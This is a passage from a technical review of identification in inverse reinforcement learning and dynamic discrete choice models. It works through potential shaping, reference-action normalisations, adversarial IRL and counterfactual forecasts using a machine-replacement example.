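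Random behaviour doesn't always reveal how much better one action is than another. Some inverse reinforcement learning experiments use what O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls wind shocks. The agent takes its best action with some fixed probability, and otherwise takes one picked at random from all the available actions. If 20% of decisions to keep or replace a machine were made at random, 10% of owners would take the worse action, whether it was slightly worse or disastrous. The 90% and 10% shares would show which action was better, but not by how much.

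Wind of this kind would explain the recorded share for new machines but not for worn machines. Under wind, owners would replace either 10% or 90% of worn machines, unless the two actions tie exactly. An observer with shares from many states could therefore often tell wind from preference shocks, because wind makes departures equally common in every state.

O'Briant illustrates the difference with an agent moving around a small grid in which each cell has a payoff. With payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0 and preference shocks of standard deviation 1, the agent only slightly favours the central cell, which has the highest payoff. When O'Briant multiplies all the payoffs by 10, the agent goes to the centre and stays there. With wind instead of preference shocks, multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the best route is the same at any scale.

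Another example in the paper suggests that choices made under wind can depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, so O'Briant's conclusion that at most the order is identifiable is somewhat too strong. The example is a grid with payoffs of 100, 50 and 0 and a cliff of cells worth −1,000. When wind moves the agent 30% of the time, the agent still heads for the 100 but largely avoids collecting the 50 on the way, because the detour might end on the cliff. When wind moves it half the time, the agent gives up on both and stays as far from the cliff as it can. But these choices provide only inequalities, like the range of replacement costs from 0 to 2.64 in the first section, and they don't identify the overall scale of the payoffs.

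### O'Briant's simulations

O'Briant ran three methods on simulated data to see how much the type of noise matters for estimation. Rust's nested fixed point method solves the agent's problem for each trial reward and searches for the reward that makes the observed choices most likely. The other two are maximum-margin methods from machine learning. Both simulate an agent under a trial reward and compare how often it visits each kind of cell with how often the expert does. The linear programming method, based on Ng and Russell's, can only return payoffs of −1, 0 or 1. The projection method, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, gradually adjusts the payoffs until the agent's visit frequencies roughly match the expert's.

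The agent lives on a grid of five cells by five. Each period it can move up, down, left or right or stay where it is, and its discount factor is 0.95. O'Briant used grids with three, four and five different payoffs, and generated 10, 50 or 100 paths of ten steps each, with 20 trials for every combination. The noise was either wind on 30% of moves or a normal shock with standard deviation 1 for each action. The two machine-learning methods simulated whichever kind of noise was present, but the nested fixed point method always assumed preference shocks. All estimates were rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. These are the average estimates from 1,000 observations on two of the grids:

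| Noise | True payoffs | Nested fixed point | Projection | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference shocks | 1, 0.95, −1 | 0.99, 0.94, −1 | 0.97, 0.93, −1 | 0.95, 0.95, −1 |
| Wind | 1, 0.95, −1 | 1, −0.87, −0.81 | 0.94, 0.58, −1 | 1, 0.10, −1 |
| Preference shocks | 1, 0.36, 0.36, 0.33, −1 | 1, 0.37, 0.38, 0.32, −1 | 1, 0.35, 0.41, 0.30, −1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| Wind | 1, 0.36, 0.36, 0.33, −1 | 1, −0.02, 0.18, −0.58, −1 | 1, 0.41, 0.19, 0.16, −0.96 | 1, −0.10, 0, −0.10, −1 |

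The nested fixed point and projection methods both came close to the true payoffs with preference shocks, but every method did worse with wind. The nested fixed point method used the wrong model of the noise, so its large errors don't show that the payoffs were impossible to identify. The projection method's failures are better evidence of missing information, because it used the right model. On the grid with three payoffs, its estimates of the middle one had a standard deviation of 0.65 across trials even with 1,000 observations.

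O'Briant says that preference shocks allow full identification, but the result requires both the shocks and a restriction on the payoffs. With 25 cells and five actions, there are 125 rewards to recover from only 100 free choice probabilities, which leaves one number per state undetermined. O'Briant assumes that the payoff depends only on the cell and takes a few values in a known pattern, which removes nearly all of this freedom on this grid. Potential shaping would keep the payoff independent of the action only if Φ were the same in each cell as in its neighbours, and hence the same everywhere. Shaping could then only add a constant, which the rescaling removes. Because of the rescaling, the simulations don't test whether a method recovers the scale of the payoffs, although scale is one of the main things that preference shocks make it possible to learn.

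The projection method's advantage is speed, at least on small problems. With three payoffs and 100 observations, it took 2 seconds on average, compared with 55 for the nested fixed point method, and solved the agent's problem 20 times instead of 406. O'Briant recommends it for problems with many parameters, but with five payoffs and 1,000 observations it was slower, taking 386 seconds compared with 66 for the nested fixed point method.

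O'Briant, in *Essays in Econometrics and Machine Learning*, also compared the two approaches on 2013 records of New York taxi drivers' morning work. The inverse reinforcement learning objective was flatter than the likelihood, so a wider range of payoffs counted as acceptable. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this ambiguity comes partly from the method. If the method compares only how often the agent visits each kind of place, two rewards that predict different choices may still score almost equally well.

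## Choosing a restriction that selects one reward

The choice shares leave one number per state undetermined, so an analyst who wants a single reward needs one additional fact or assumption for each state. Some questions can be answered without these additions. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the log-probability reward is enough to compare any two policies under the existing transition probabilities, because potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. For example, starting from a new machine and leaving the shocks aside, replacing machines only when they are worn is worth 2.98 more than never replacing them. Every reward that fits the shares gives this figure, but the figure doesn't determine the cost of running a worn machine, and many forecasts for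 changed transition probabilities depend on that cost.

### A reference action

Economists usually take the reward of one action, the reference action a*, as known in every state. With σ = 1, every reward that fits the choice probabilities satisfies

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s')|s,a].

Applying this to a* and rearranging gives

V(s) = r(s,a*) − log π(a*|s) + β E[V(s')|s,a*].

V is the only unknown, and each state gives one linear equation. These equations have exactly one solution, for the same reason that the Bellman equation does. The analyst then substitutes V into the first formula to find the rewards of the other actions.

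Suppose that replacing a machine is worth 0 in both states. Replacement always leads to a new machine, so

V(new) = 2.303 + 0.9 V(new), which gives V(new) = 23.03

V(worn) = 0.693 + 0.9 V(new) = 21.42

r(new, keep) = log 0.9 + V(new) − 0.9 [0.5 V(new) + 0.5 V(worn)] = 2.921

r(worn, keep) = log 0.5 + V(worn) − 0.9 V(worn) = 1.448.

Now suppose instead that keeping a machine is worth 0 in both states. The same steps give

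V(worn) = 0.693 + 0.9 V(worn), which gives V(worn) = 6.93

V(new) = 0.105 + 0.45 V(new) + 0.45 V(worn), which gives V(new) = 5.86

r(new, replace) = log 0.1 + V(new) − 0.9 V(new) = −1.716

r(worn, replace) = log 0.5 + V(worn) − 0.9 V(new) = 0.962.

Both sets of rewards fit the data exactly, but they imply opposite preferences between new and worn machines. A new machine is worth 1.61 more than a worn one if we set the reward for replacing to 0, but 1.07 less if we set the reward for keeping to 0.

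Fixing the reward of the reference action rules out no choice probabilities, and in that sense Kang is right to call it a normalisation rather than a restriction. But the owner of a machine gets some actual reward from replacing it, and an analyst who assumes the wrong value will get the other rewards wrong too.

This error does less damage if it is the same in every state. If a replacement costs 2 in both states, an analyst who sets the cost to 0 overstates every reward by 2 but makes no other mistake. This is why keeping was worth 0.92 and −0.55 in earlier sections. So the analyst mainly needs to know that the cost is the same for new and worn machines, and can be wrong about the amount.

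An error that differs between states is more serious. Suppose the analyst assumes a replacement cost of 2 in both states, but removing a worn machine costs 0.5 extra. The inferred reward for keeping a new machine is then 0.23 too low, and the reward for keeping a worn one is 0.05 too high. If the overlooked 0.5 applies to new machines instead, both inferred rewards are too high, by 0.73 and 0.45. The errors are larger in the second case because an owner who always takes the reference action replaces a new machine in every later period, so the mistake enters the equation for V again each time.

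Kang allows the reference to be a different action in different states, which helps when no single action is common everywhere.

### Doing nothing and leaving for good

Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) brought this approach to machine learning in *Deep PQR*, calling the reference action an anchor action. Their method estimates the choice probabilities with a neural network, solves the reference-action equation using the periods in which agents took the anchor action, and then estimates the expected next-period values by regression. They prove that it recovers the true reward when the analyst knows the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and the anchor action's reward.

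Geng and colleagues suggest doing nothing as the typical anchor, with a reward of zero. This suits their application to airlines deciding which markets to enter, because an airline that stays out of a market earns nothing there, however many passengers or rivals the market has. But keeping a machine is also a way of doing nothing, and its payoff presumably falls as the machine wears. Setting that payoff to zero led to the odd conclusion that owners prefer worn machines. An action makes a good anchor when the analyst knows how its payoff varies with the state, whether or not the action amounts to doing nothing.

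An action that ends the decision process is especially convenient. If exit has a known reward of 0 and nothing follows it, the equation for V reduces to

V(s) = −log π(exit|s).

The analyst can read the value of each state directly from the share of agents who leave, without solving any equations and without knowing the discount factor. (The discount factor is still necessary for the rewards of the other actions.)

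*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) uses exit in this way to study 15 months of reading and payment records from a serialised-fiction platform. Rawat and Rust explain that exit in this model has a reward of 0 and leads to a state that the reader never leaves and whose potential is 0. These two values determine the potential at every episode, and then the reward of reading.

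Suppose that after a cliffhanger 60% of readers pay for the next episode, 35% wait until it is free and 5% abandon the story. The value of being at the cliffhanger is then −log 0.05 = 3.00. If 20% of readers abandon the story after the next episode, the value there is −log 0.2 = 1.61. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward of reading now is log 0.6 + 3.00 − 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.04. A reader who waits is still at the cliffhanger next period, so the reward of waiting is log 0.35 + 3.00 − 0.9 × 3.00 = −0.75.

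Sometimes the analyst knows more than one reward. econirl's *Serialized-Content Example*, a page of software documentation, describes a synthetic case where waiting costs nothing. If waiting and exit both have a reward of 0, the analyst has twice as many known rewards as necessary and can check them against each other. When 5% of readers leave, 74% should wait, so a waiting rate of 35% would mean that at least one assumption is wrong.

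Exit is a credible reference if the payoff from leaving is the same wherever the agent leaves. That may not hold for fiction, because leaving at a cliffhanger could be more frustrating than leaving at the end of a chapter. If the payoff from leaving at a cliffhanger is actually −1, the reward of reading falls from 1.04 to 0.04. Exit must also be permanent. A reader who can return later keeps an option whose value depends on the story so far, so the payoff from leaving varies between episodes. The payoff also varies for firms that close down, because what they get for their equipment depends on its quantity and age.

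### Known averages

Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the reference action to a reference policy. The analyst chooses a policy ν, which may take several actions with positive probability, and assumes that its average reward in each state is a known number g(s). Averaging the formula for r(s,a) over the actions of ν gives

V(s) = g(s) − Σₐ ν(a|s) log π(a|s) + β Σₐ ν(a|s) E[V(s')|s,a].

This again gives a linear system with one equation per state and a single solution. Using a reference action a* is the special case in which ν always takes a*. Van der Laan and colleagues also show that knowing the discounted value of following ν from each state is equivalent to knowing g, which can be computed from that value and the transition probabilities.

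A common choice is to let ν pick every action equally often and set g to 0, so that the rewards in each state add up to zero. In the machine example, the rewards for keeping and replacing are then 1.247 and −1.247 when the machine is new, and 0.297 and −0.297 when it is worn. This convention treats all actions alike, but there is seldom a reason to think it true. The average reward for new machines would be zero only if their earnings equaled their replacement cost. The convention also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If a second dealer offers the same replacement machine, replacement counts twice in the average, even though its cost is unchanged.

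A known average is much more credible when it comes from data. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using a separate dataset that records rewards for actions drawn from ν. For example, a manufacturer might have tossed a coin to decide whether to replace each machine and recorded the cost of each decision. The average cost in each state would then provide g, once the analyst converted it from dollars into units of the shock scale. One practical advantage of a reference action whose reward really is zero is that it needs no conversion.

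### Functional forms and equal payoffs

Many applied studies instead assume a formula for the reward with a few unknown parameters. Rust did this for bus engines and estimated the cost of replacing one. He could estimate this cost because he assumed that it didn't depend on the old engine's mileage and that running costs started from zero for an engine with no mileage. This differs from Kang's description of the study, in which replacement is the reference action and its payoff is specified in advance.

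For the machines, the same assumptions are that keeping a new machine is worth 0 and that replacement costs the same in both states. They imply that replacement costs 2.921 and that running a worn machine costs 1.473 per period. Subtracting 2.921 from each of the rewards found by setting replacement to 0 gives the same values. The table compares the four restrictions.

| Restriction | Keep new | Replace new | Keep worn | Replace worn | V(new) − V(worn) |
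|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing is worth 0 | 2.921 | 0 | 1.448 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Keeping is worth 0 | 0 | −1.716 | 0 | 0.962 | −1.07 |
| Rewards in each state add up to 0 | 1.247 | −1.247 | 0.297 | −0.297 | 0.66 |
| Keeping new is worth 0 and replacing costs the same in both states | 0 | −2.921 | −1.473 | −2.921 | 1.61 |

In a model like Rust's, the reward is selected by assuming that replacing the engine gives the same reward at every mileage. Replacement leads to the same new engine whatever the old one's mileage, so any potential that varies with mileage would make the reward of replacement vary with mileage too. The assumption therefore rules out all potential shaping except adding the same number to every reward. A formula for running costs, such as one in which they rise in proportion to mileage, adds further restrictions, which the analyst can test. With 90 mileage intervals and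 two parameters, the formula will fit the replacement rates only if they follow a particular pattern.

A good fit is limited evidence for the formula, because shaped rewards outside the formula fit equally well. If the fit is poor, the estimated parameters may still be useful as a summary. Van der Laan and colleagues define them as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the reward selected by a chosen normalisation. The parameters therefore have a meaning even when the true reward isn't linear, although a different normalisation would generally give different coefficients.

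The assumption that replacement costs the same for new and worn machines is an example of an exclusion restriction, which leaves some recorded fact out of the payoff of an action. If action a has the same reward in states s₁ and s₂, then

V(s₁) − V(s₂) − β { E[V(s')|s₁,a] − E[V(s')|s₂,a] } = log π(a|s₂) − log π(a|s₁).

For replacement, the two expectations are equal, so they cancel and leave V(new) − V(worn) = log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61. Each such equality gives one linear equation. With |S| states, |S| − 1 independent equations determine the values up to a common constant, and the analyst can use any further equations as tests.

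Exclusion restrictions are attractive because the analyst needs to know only that two payoffs are equal, not what they are. For example, if machines wear faster in damp workshops than in dry ones but earn the same in both, the analyst can require each action's reward to be the same in both. This helps only if dampness changes the transition probabilities. If it doesn't, any potential that ignores dampness preserves all the equalities, and the original ambiguity remains. The restriction is false if dampness also makes the machines produce worse goods.

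### Rewards that depend only on the state

Some machine-learning researchers go further and leave the action out of the reward. This is natural for a robot that has to reach a certain place, since only its final location matters. It is much less natural when the reward includes prices or effort, which depend on what the agent does.

No state-only reward can explain the machine data. If keeping and replacing give the same reward in the current period, only their future consequences can make owners favor one over the other. Owners of worn machines replace half of them, so having a worn machine next period must have the same value as having a new one. Owners of new machines would then be indifferent too, but 90% of them keep their machines. A state-only reward that matched the 90% would predict that owners keep 98.8% of worn machines.

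Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for finding state-only rewards in large problems where the analyst doesn't know the transition probabilities but can let a policy act in the environment. The method trains this policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier tries to tell the policy's transitions from the expert's, and estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

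D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / [ exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s) ],

where π is the current policy and f is a score that the computer adjusts to improve the classification. The policy is then updated to maximise

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so this is the maximum-entropy problem with f as the reward. The two steps alternate until the classifier can do no better than guess. At that point D is 1/2 for every transition, so f(s,a,s') equals the logarithm of the expert's choice probability.

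So far, the method has only found the log-probability reward, which Kang points out contains the same information as the Hotz–Miller inversion. To separate the true reward from the potential, Fu and colleagues give the score a particular form:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + β h(s') − h(s).

Here g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. Rearranging shows that g is the log-probability reward after potential shaping with Φ = h, so g equals the true reward if h equals V.

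Training finds this h, apart from a constant, under some conditions. Suppose that the true reward r depends only on the state and that each action leads to a definite next state. The expert's log-probability is then r(s) + β V(s') − V(s). Setting this equal to f and writing Δ(s) for h(s) − V(s) gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − β Δ(s').

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so Δ must be the same at every state that the agent can reach in one step from s. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and they require chains of links to connect all the states. Then Δ equals a constant c everywhere, and g differs from the true reward only by (1 − β)c. Kang adds that every state must be reachable in one step from some state. If a state isn't reachable, the data can't determine h there, and g could take any value at that state.

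The guarantee therefore needs a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, connected states and an exact optimum. If any of them fails, the ambiguity can return.

If g can depend on the action as well as the state, every potential h has a matching g that fits the expert's choices perfectly. Fu and colleagues demonstrated this in small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the reward was 1 in one state and 0 in the others. A state-only g recovered these rewards. A g that could also depend on the action returned a shaped reward, and a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than random when they changed the transition probabilities.

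The restriction can hurt performance if it is false. When Fu and colleagues used the method for imitation alone, on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. The two scored nearly the same on a swimming task, so how much the restriction hurts seems to depend heavily on the problem.

**Random transitions.** Suppose that from any of three states, x, y and z, a safe action leads to y and a risky action leads to x or z with equal probability. If the potential is 1 at x, 2 at y and 3 at z, both actions lead to an average potential of 2. With β = 0.9, shaping then adds −0.8, 0.2 and 1.2 to the rewards in x, y and z, whichever action the agent takes. An agent with these rewards and an agent with zero reward in every state both take the safe action half the time.

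All three states in this example are linked, so it contradicts a theorem by Fu and colleagues that, when states are linked, any state-only reward that explains the behaviour equals the true reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the potential is the same at every possible next state, but when transitions are random, only its expected value at the next state has to be the same for every action. Kang states the missing condition, that only a constant potential has the same expected value at the next state under every action.

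This condition is often easy to meet. In Fu and colleagues' random problems, it imposes 3 equalities in each of 16 states, 48 in all, on only 15 differences in potential. This is probably why their method recovered the true payoffs even though the transitions were random.

Random transitions also complicate training. The expert's choice probability doesn't depend on which next state occurs, but h(s') does, so f generally can't match the log-probability exactly. Kang describes a variant by Zhan and colleagues that replaces h(s') with an estimate of its expected value. This solves the matching problem, but the ambiguity in the three-state example remains.

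**States that are not connected.** Suppose that day states lead only to night states and night states only to day states, whatever a worker does. Then no link connects a day state with a night state. Adding 10 to the reward in every day state and subtracting 9 in every night state is potential shaping with a potential of 10 by day and 0 by night. It changes no choices, because the worker can't make the day come any sooner, so we can't tell from the choices whether the worker prefers days to nights. Fu and colleagues note that allowing the agent to stay in its current state is enough to connect the states, provided that it can eventually get from any state to any other.

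If training stops before the policy matches the expert, f depends on the current policy and classifier and need not equal the expert's log-probability. Fu and colleagues found that rewards from the end of training tended to suit the latest policy and were hard to use for training a new one from scratch. To reduce this problem, they also trained the classifier on transitions from the previous 20 rounds.

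Their results on a larger problem show that the recovered reward can be useful without being exact. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the original robot. If the method had recovered the true reward up to a constant, the first two scores should have been much closer.

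### Combining adversarial training with a reference action

Geng and colleagues argue that state-only rewards and deterministic transitions are hard to justify in many economic settings. Their method can use adversarial training to estimate the choice probabilities, but it uses the anchor action to find the reward, so rewards can depend on actions and transitions can be random.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang build the reference action into the adversarial method. They fix the reward of exit and the potential after exit at 0, so the score for exit is −h(s). At the optimum this equals log π(exit|s), so h(s) must be −log π(exit|s), the same value that the exit formula gave directly. The reward of paying for an episode can then differ from the reward of waiting for it. They also allow for different types of reader, and find that two groups, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, account for most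 of the reading and nearly all of the purchases.

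## Predicting choices after the environment changes

An analyst who has settled on one of the rewards that fit the data usually wants a forecast from it. A manufacturer might ask what a subsidy for replacements would do, or how owners would react to machines that wear out faster. For the subsidy it makes no difference which reward the analyst picked, because every reward that fits the recorded choices gives the same forecast. For faster wear, a different pick can turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. (Both claims take the discount factor and the shock distribution as known and the recorded shares as exact. Estimation error is a separate problem.)

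### Adding a known amount to the reward

Suppose an intervention adds a known amount δ(s,a) to the reward and leaves the transition probabilities alone. If r and r' both fit the data, they differ by potential shaping, so

r'(s,a) + δ(s,a) = [ r(s,a) + δ(s,a) ] + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')|s,a].

The rewards after the intervention therefore differ by potential shaping too, with the same Φ, and the agent makes the same choices under both.

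This lets the analyst work with whichever reward is most convenient, which is usually the log-probability reward. With a permanent subsidy of 0.5 for replacing either kind of machine, the soft Bellman equation becomes

V(new) = log[ 0.9 exp(0.45 V(new) + 0.45 V(worn)) + 0.1 exp(0.5 + 0.9 V(new)) ]

V(worn) = log[ 0.5 exp(0.9 V(worn)) + 0.5 exp(0.5 + 0.9 V(new)) ].

The solution is V(new) = 1.45 and V(worn) = 1.66. Replacement rises from 10% to 14.3% for new machines and from 50% to 57.6% for worn ones. Setting either the reward for replacing or the reward for keeping to 0 gives exactly these rates, even though the two restrictions imply different answers about which machine is better to own.

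The log-probability reward makes both values zero before the subsidy, so the values after it, 1.45 and 1.66, are also the owners' gains from the subsidy. Shaping adds the same Φ(s) to a state's value before and after the subsidy, so these gains are the same under every reward that fits the observed choices.

A subsidy that lasted only one period would shift the odds of replacement and raise the replacement rates further, to 15.5% and 62.2%. The permanent subsidy has a smaller effect because an owner who keeps a worn machine can still collect the subsidy later. An analyst who assumed that owners care only about the current period would wrongly predict 15.5% and 62.2% for the permanent subsidy too. The forecast depends on the discount factor and on the size of the subsidy in units of the shock scale, but not on the reference action.

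In *Another Look at the Identification of Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Aguirregabiria (2007) proved a version of this result for a choice between two actions over a finite horizon and applied it to retirement. According to *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021), later papers by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and by Norets and Tang extended the result to infinite horizons. Both papers also showed that forecasts are generally not identified when the transition probabilities change.

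### Changing the transition probabilities

The reason is easiest to see by rewriting the agent's problem. With σ = 1, every reward that fits the old data has the form log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s')|s,a], where the expectation uses the old transition probabilities. Write Ẽ for an expectation under the new ones. Potential shaping under the new transitions doesn't affect choices in the new environment, so we can subtract V(s) and add β Ẽ[V(s')|s,a]. The agent then behaves as if its reward were

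log π(a|s) + β { Ẽ[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,a] }.

The term in braces is the change in the expected value of next period's state, calculated with the old state values V. A change in transitions is therefore equivalent to adding an amount to the reward, as a subsidy does, except that this amount depends on V, which the recorded choices do not determine.

Now suppose that a new machine, if kept, always wears out within one period. Only one of the four state-action pairs is affected. The payoff from keeping a new machine changes by

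0.9 × [ V(worn) − 0.5 V(new) − 0.5 V(worn) ] = −0.45 × [ V(new) − V(worn) ].

If the analyst sets the reward for replacing to 0, a new machine is worth 1.61 more than a worn one, so faster wear acts like a charge of 0.72 on keeping a new machine. If the analyst sets the reward for keeping to 0, a worn machine is worth 1.07 more than a new one, and faster wear acts like a bonus of 0.48. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives these forecasts:

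| Restriction | V(new) − V(worn) in the data | Effect on keeping a new machine | New machines replaced | Worn machines replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing is worth 0 | 1.61 | −0.72 | 12.8% | 39.1% |
| Rewards in each state add up to 0 | 0.66 | −0.30 | 11.1% | 45.5% |
| Log-probability reward | 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Keeping is worth 0 | −1.07 | +0.48 | 8.3% | 57.0% |

The top and bottom rows move in opposite directions for both kinds of machine. In the top row, owners value new machines, and faster wear makes a new machine less worth buying, so fewer owners of worn machines replace them. In the bottom row, owners prefer worn machines, and faster wear makes replacement a quicker way to get another worn one.

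All four forecasts come from rewards that fit the original data perfectly. The forecasts differ only because these rewards imply different gaps between the two state values. The gap equals 1.61 plus the reward for replacing a new machine minus the reward for replacing a worn one. If replacement costs the same in both states, the forecast is 12.8% and 39.1% whether the cost is 0, 2 or 2.92, so the analyst can forecast correctly without knowing the reward.

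Even a rough idea of the two replacement costs is enough to tell whether replacement of worn machines rises or falls. It falls unless replacing a worn machine costs over 1.61 less than replacing a new one. If replacing a new machine costs 2, replacing a worn one would have to cost less than 0.39, which is implausible because the purchase is the same. In this example, the bottom row results from a bad restriction, and an analyst with basic knowledge of machines would reject it. Most applications have more states and less obvious costs, but the same approach can work there. Kalouptsidi and colleagues mention later work, with Kitamura and Lima, on bounding the possible forecasts when the restrictions are too weak to give a single one.

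Predictions are less reliable when a method never separates the reward from the transitions. Rawat and Rust discuss one such method, generative adversarial imitation learning, which is an earlier relative of Fu and colleagues' method. Its classifier compares how often the expert and the current policy visit each state-action pair. Those frequencies depend on the transition probabilities, so a reward built from the classifier's score also depends on the old transitions, and a policy trained on that reward can fail badly when the transitions change.

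### Bans, discounts and other interventions

Removing an action, like adding a known amount to the reward, leads to the same predicted choices under every reward that fits the observed ones. Shaping changes the values of all actions in a state equally, so the differences among the remaining actions do not depend on which of these rewards is used. For example, if the government bans the replacement of new machines, replacement of worn ones falls from 50% to 47.6%, because a new machine is worth less without the option to replace it. Van der Laan and colleagues give the corresponding result for restricted menus, such as when a platform withdraws an option or a hospital limits treatments. Their result also allows the agent to become more or less random at the same time, provided that the analyst specifies by how much. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add that if removing an action also removes states,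 the prediction requires a further condition on the transitions between the remaining states.

Forecasts for percentage changes depend on the restriction the analyst uses to fix the level of rewards. If a replacement costs 2, a 25% discount is a subsidy of 0.5 and gives the replacement rates above, 14.3% and 57.6%. If a replacement costs 2.92, the discount is worth 0.73 and the rates are 16.7% and 61.0%. If the analyst has set the cost to 0, the discount has no effect. If the analyst has instead set the reward for keeping to 0, the forecast for worn machines falls to 48.1%, because that restriction makes replacing a worn machine a gain of 0.96, and the discount reduces that gain by a quarter.

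Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same problem in a simulated model of firms entering and leaving a market. The data don't separately determine the cost of entry, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value a firm gets on leaving, so researchers commonly set one of them to zero. Setting fixed costs to zero makes operating look very profitable, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values must be high to explain why firms don't all enter and stay. A percentage subsidy on those inflated entry costs then makes it profitable in the model to enter and leave repeatedly, which exaggerates the subsidy's effect on turnover and welfare. Setting scrap values to zero instead lowers the estimated entry costs, possibly below zero, and the predicted effects of the subsidy can be in the wrong direction.

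A general result covers almost any change in the model. Choices after a change in payoffs can be identified only under restrictive conditions, unless the change just adds known amounts to payoffs. The analyst can check these conditions using the transition data. They generally fail when one group of agents is given another group's payoffs, as in a forecast of how the newer buses' superintendents would behave with the older buses' replacement costs. They hold for a new action if its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of existing actions. When agents choose only once, the conditions on transitions disappear, so more forecasts are identified.

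Assumptions about functional form can also help. Many applied papers forecast the effects of market conditions becoming more volatile or of a shift in their long-run average. These are changes in transitions, so the forecasts aren't identified without further assumptions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the parametric assumptions in most of these papers are enough to identify the forecasts, even where some of the individual parameters remain undetermined. The assumption of equal replacement costs identified the forecast for the machines in the same way. These forecasts still depend on the assumptions being correct.

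**Welfare.** Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying behaviour after a change is necessary, but not always sufficient, for identifying the change's effect on welfare. For example, suppose the owner of a worn machine unexpectedly receives a new one as a gift. Every reward function that fits the observed choices predicts the same choices afterwards, because the owner behaves like any other owner of a new machine. But the gift makes the owner better off by 1.61 if we assume replacing is worth 0, and worse off by 1.07 if we assume keeping is worth 0.

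Van der Laan and colleagues' theorem about comparing policies has a similar limit. It applies only when the analyst uses the agent's own discount factor and the existing transitions. At the agent's discount factor of 0.9, replacing only worn machines is worth 2.98 more than never replacing. For a regulator who discounts at 0.95, the difference is 7.84 if the reward for replacing is set to 0 and 6.19 if the reward for keeping is set to 0.

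Real policies also tend to change several things at once. The effects of a road toll or closure look safe to predict for a single driver, because a toll adds to the cost of one route and a closure removes an action. If thousands of drivers divert, however, travel times change on the other roads. In their review of transport research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward that reproduces current behaviour need not support a credible forecast for a toll or a closure. They argue that when travellers affect one another through congestion, the analyst also needs a model of the whole network. Gillingham and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty in their study of Danish car taxes by computing a new market equilibrium for each tax.

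### Is the reference action a normalisation?

Kang calls the assumption of a known reference action "a normalization, not a restriction", because it fixes only the location of the reward and rules out no pattern of recorded choices. But Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, predictions of choices after the environment changes can be wrong too.

Neither Kang nor Rawat and Rust made a mathematical error. Kang's point holds even for the subsidy and the ban, which create environments nobody has recorded, because the choice of reference action does not affect those predictions. Rawat and Rust are right about faster wear and percentage discounts, where the assumption determines the answer. Kang's wording is more likely to mislead, because "location" suggests one number for the whole model, such as the zero of a utility scale. But the assumption fixes a number in every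 state, and the differences between those numbers represent the agent's preferences among states.

So the same assumption can be a normalisation for one forecast and a substantive claim for another, sometimes within a single study. Kalouptsidi and colleagues demonstrate this with Scott's model of American farmland, in which owners decide each year whether to plant crops and pay a cost for switching. Scott set some of the switching costs to zero for want of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on land resale prices, which they treated as a measure of the value of being in each state, and rejected Scott's zeros. (This requires its own assumptions about the land market.)

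They then made two forecasts with each version of the model. Both versions gave exactly the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, which is the elasticity an analyst needs to study farm subsidies or biofuel mandates. But they predicted responses in different directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, meant to resemble a fertiliser tax. The response to a rise of a known amount would be identified, so the predictions must differ because the size or form of this rise depends on the undetermined costs.

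An analyst who reports a forecast should say whether it depends on the choice of reference action. Recomputing it under a second reference action takes little extra work. If the forecast changes, the reader needs to know why the analyst chose the original reference action.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Most tests of these models check predictions on data held back from estimation. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-back sample of Pittsburgh taxi trips. That is useful evidence about the features and the softmax rule. But the held-back trips took place on the same roads, where rewards that differ only by potential shaping make the same predictions, so the test can't distinguish between them. Tran and colleagues similarly argue that assessing whether a method has recovered the traveller's utility requires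 either an actual intervention or simulated data with known parameters. They find that transport research still has little evidence from interventions.

Todd and Wolpin (2006) tested a model's predictions against a randomised experiment. Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families whose children attended school, and the government randomly chose which villages would receive it first. Todd and Wolpin estimated a dynamic model of parents' decisions about schooling and fertility using only data from before the payments began. They then predicted the programme's effects, and their predictions tracked the experimental estimates. This is a much harder test than predicting choices in a held-back sample, because no family in the estimation data had ever received the subsidy.

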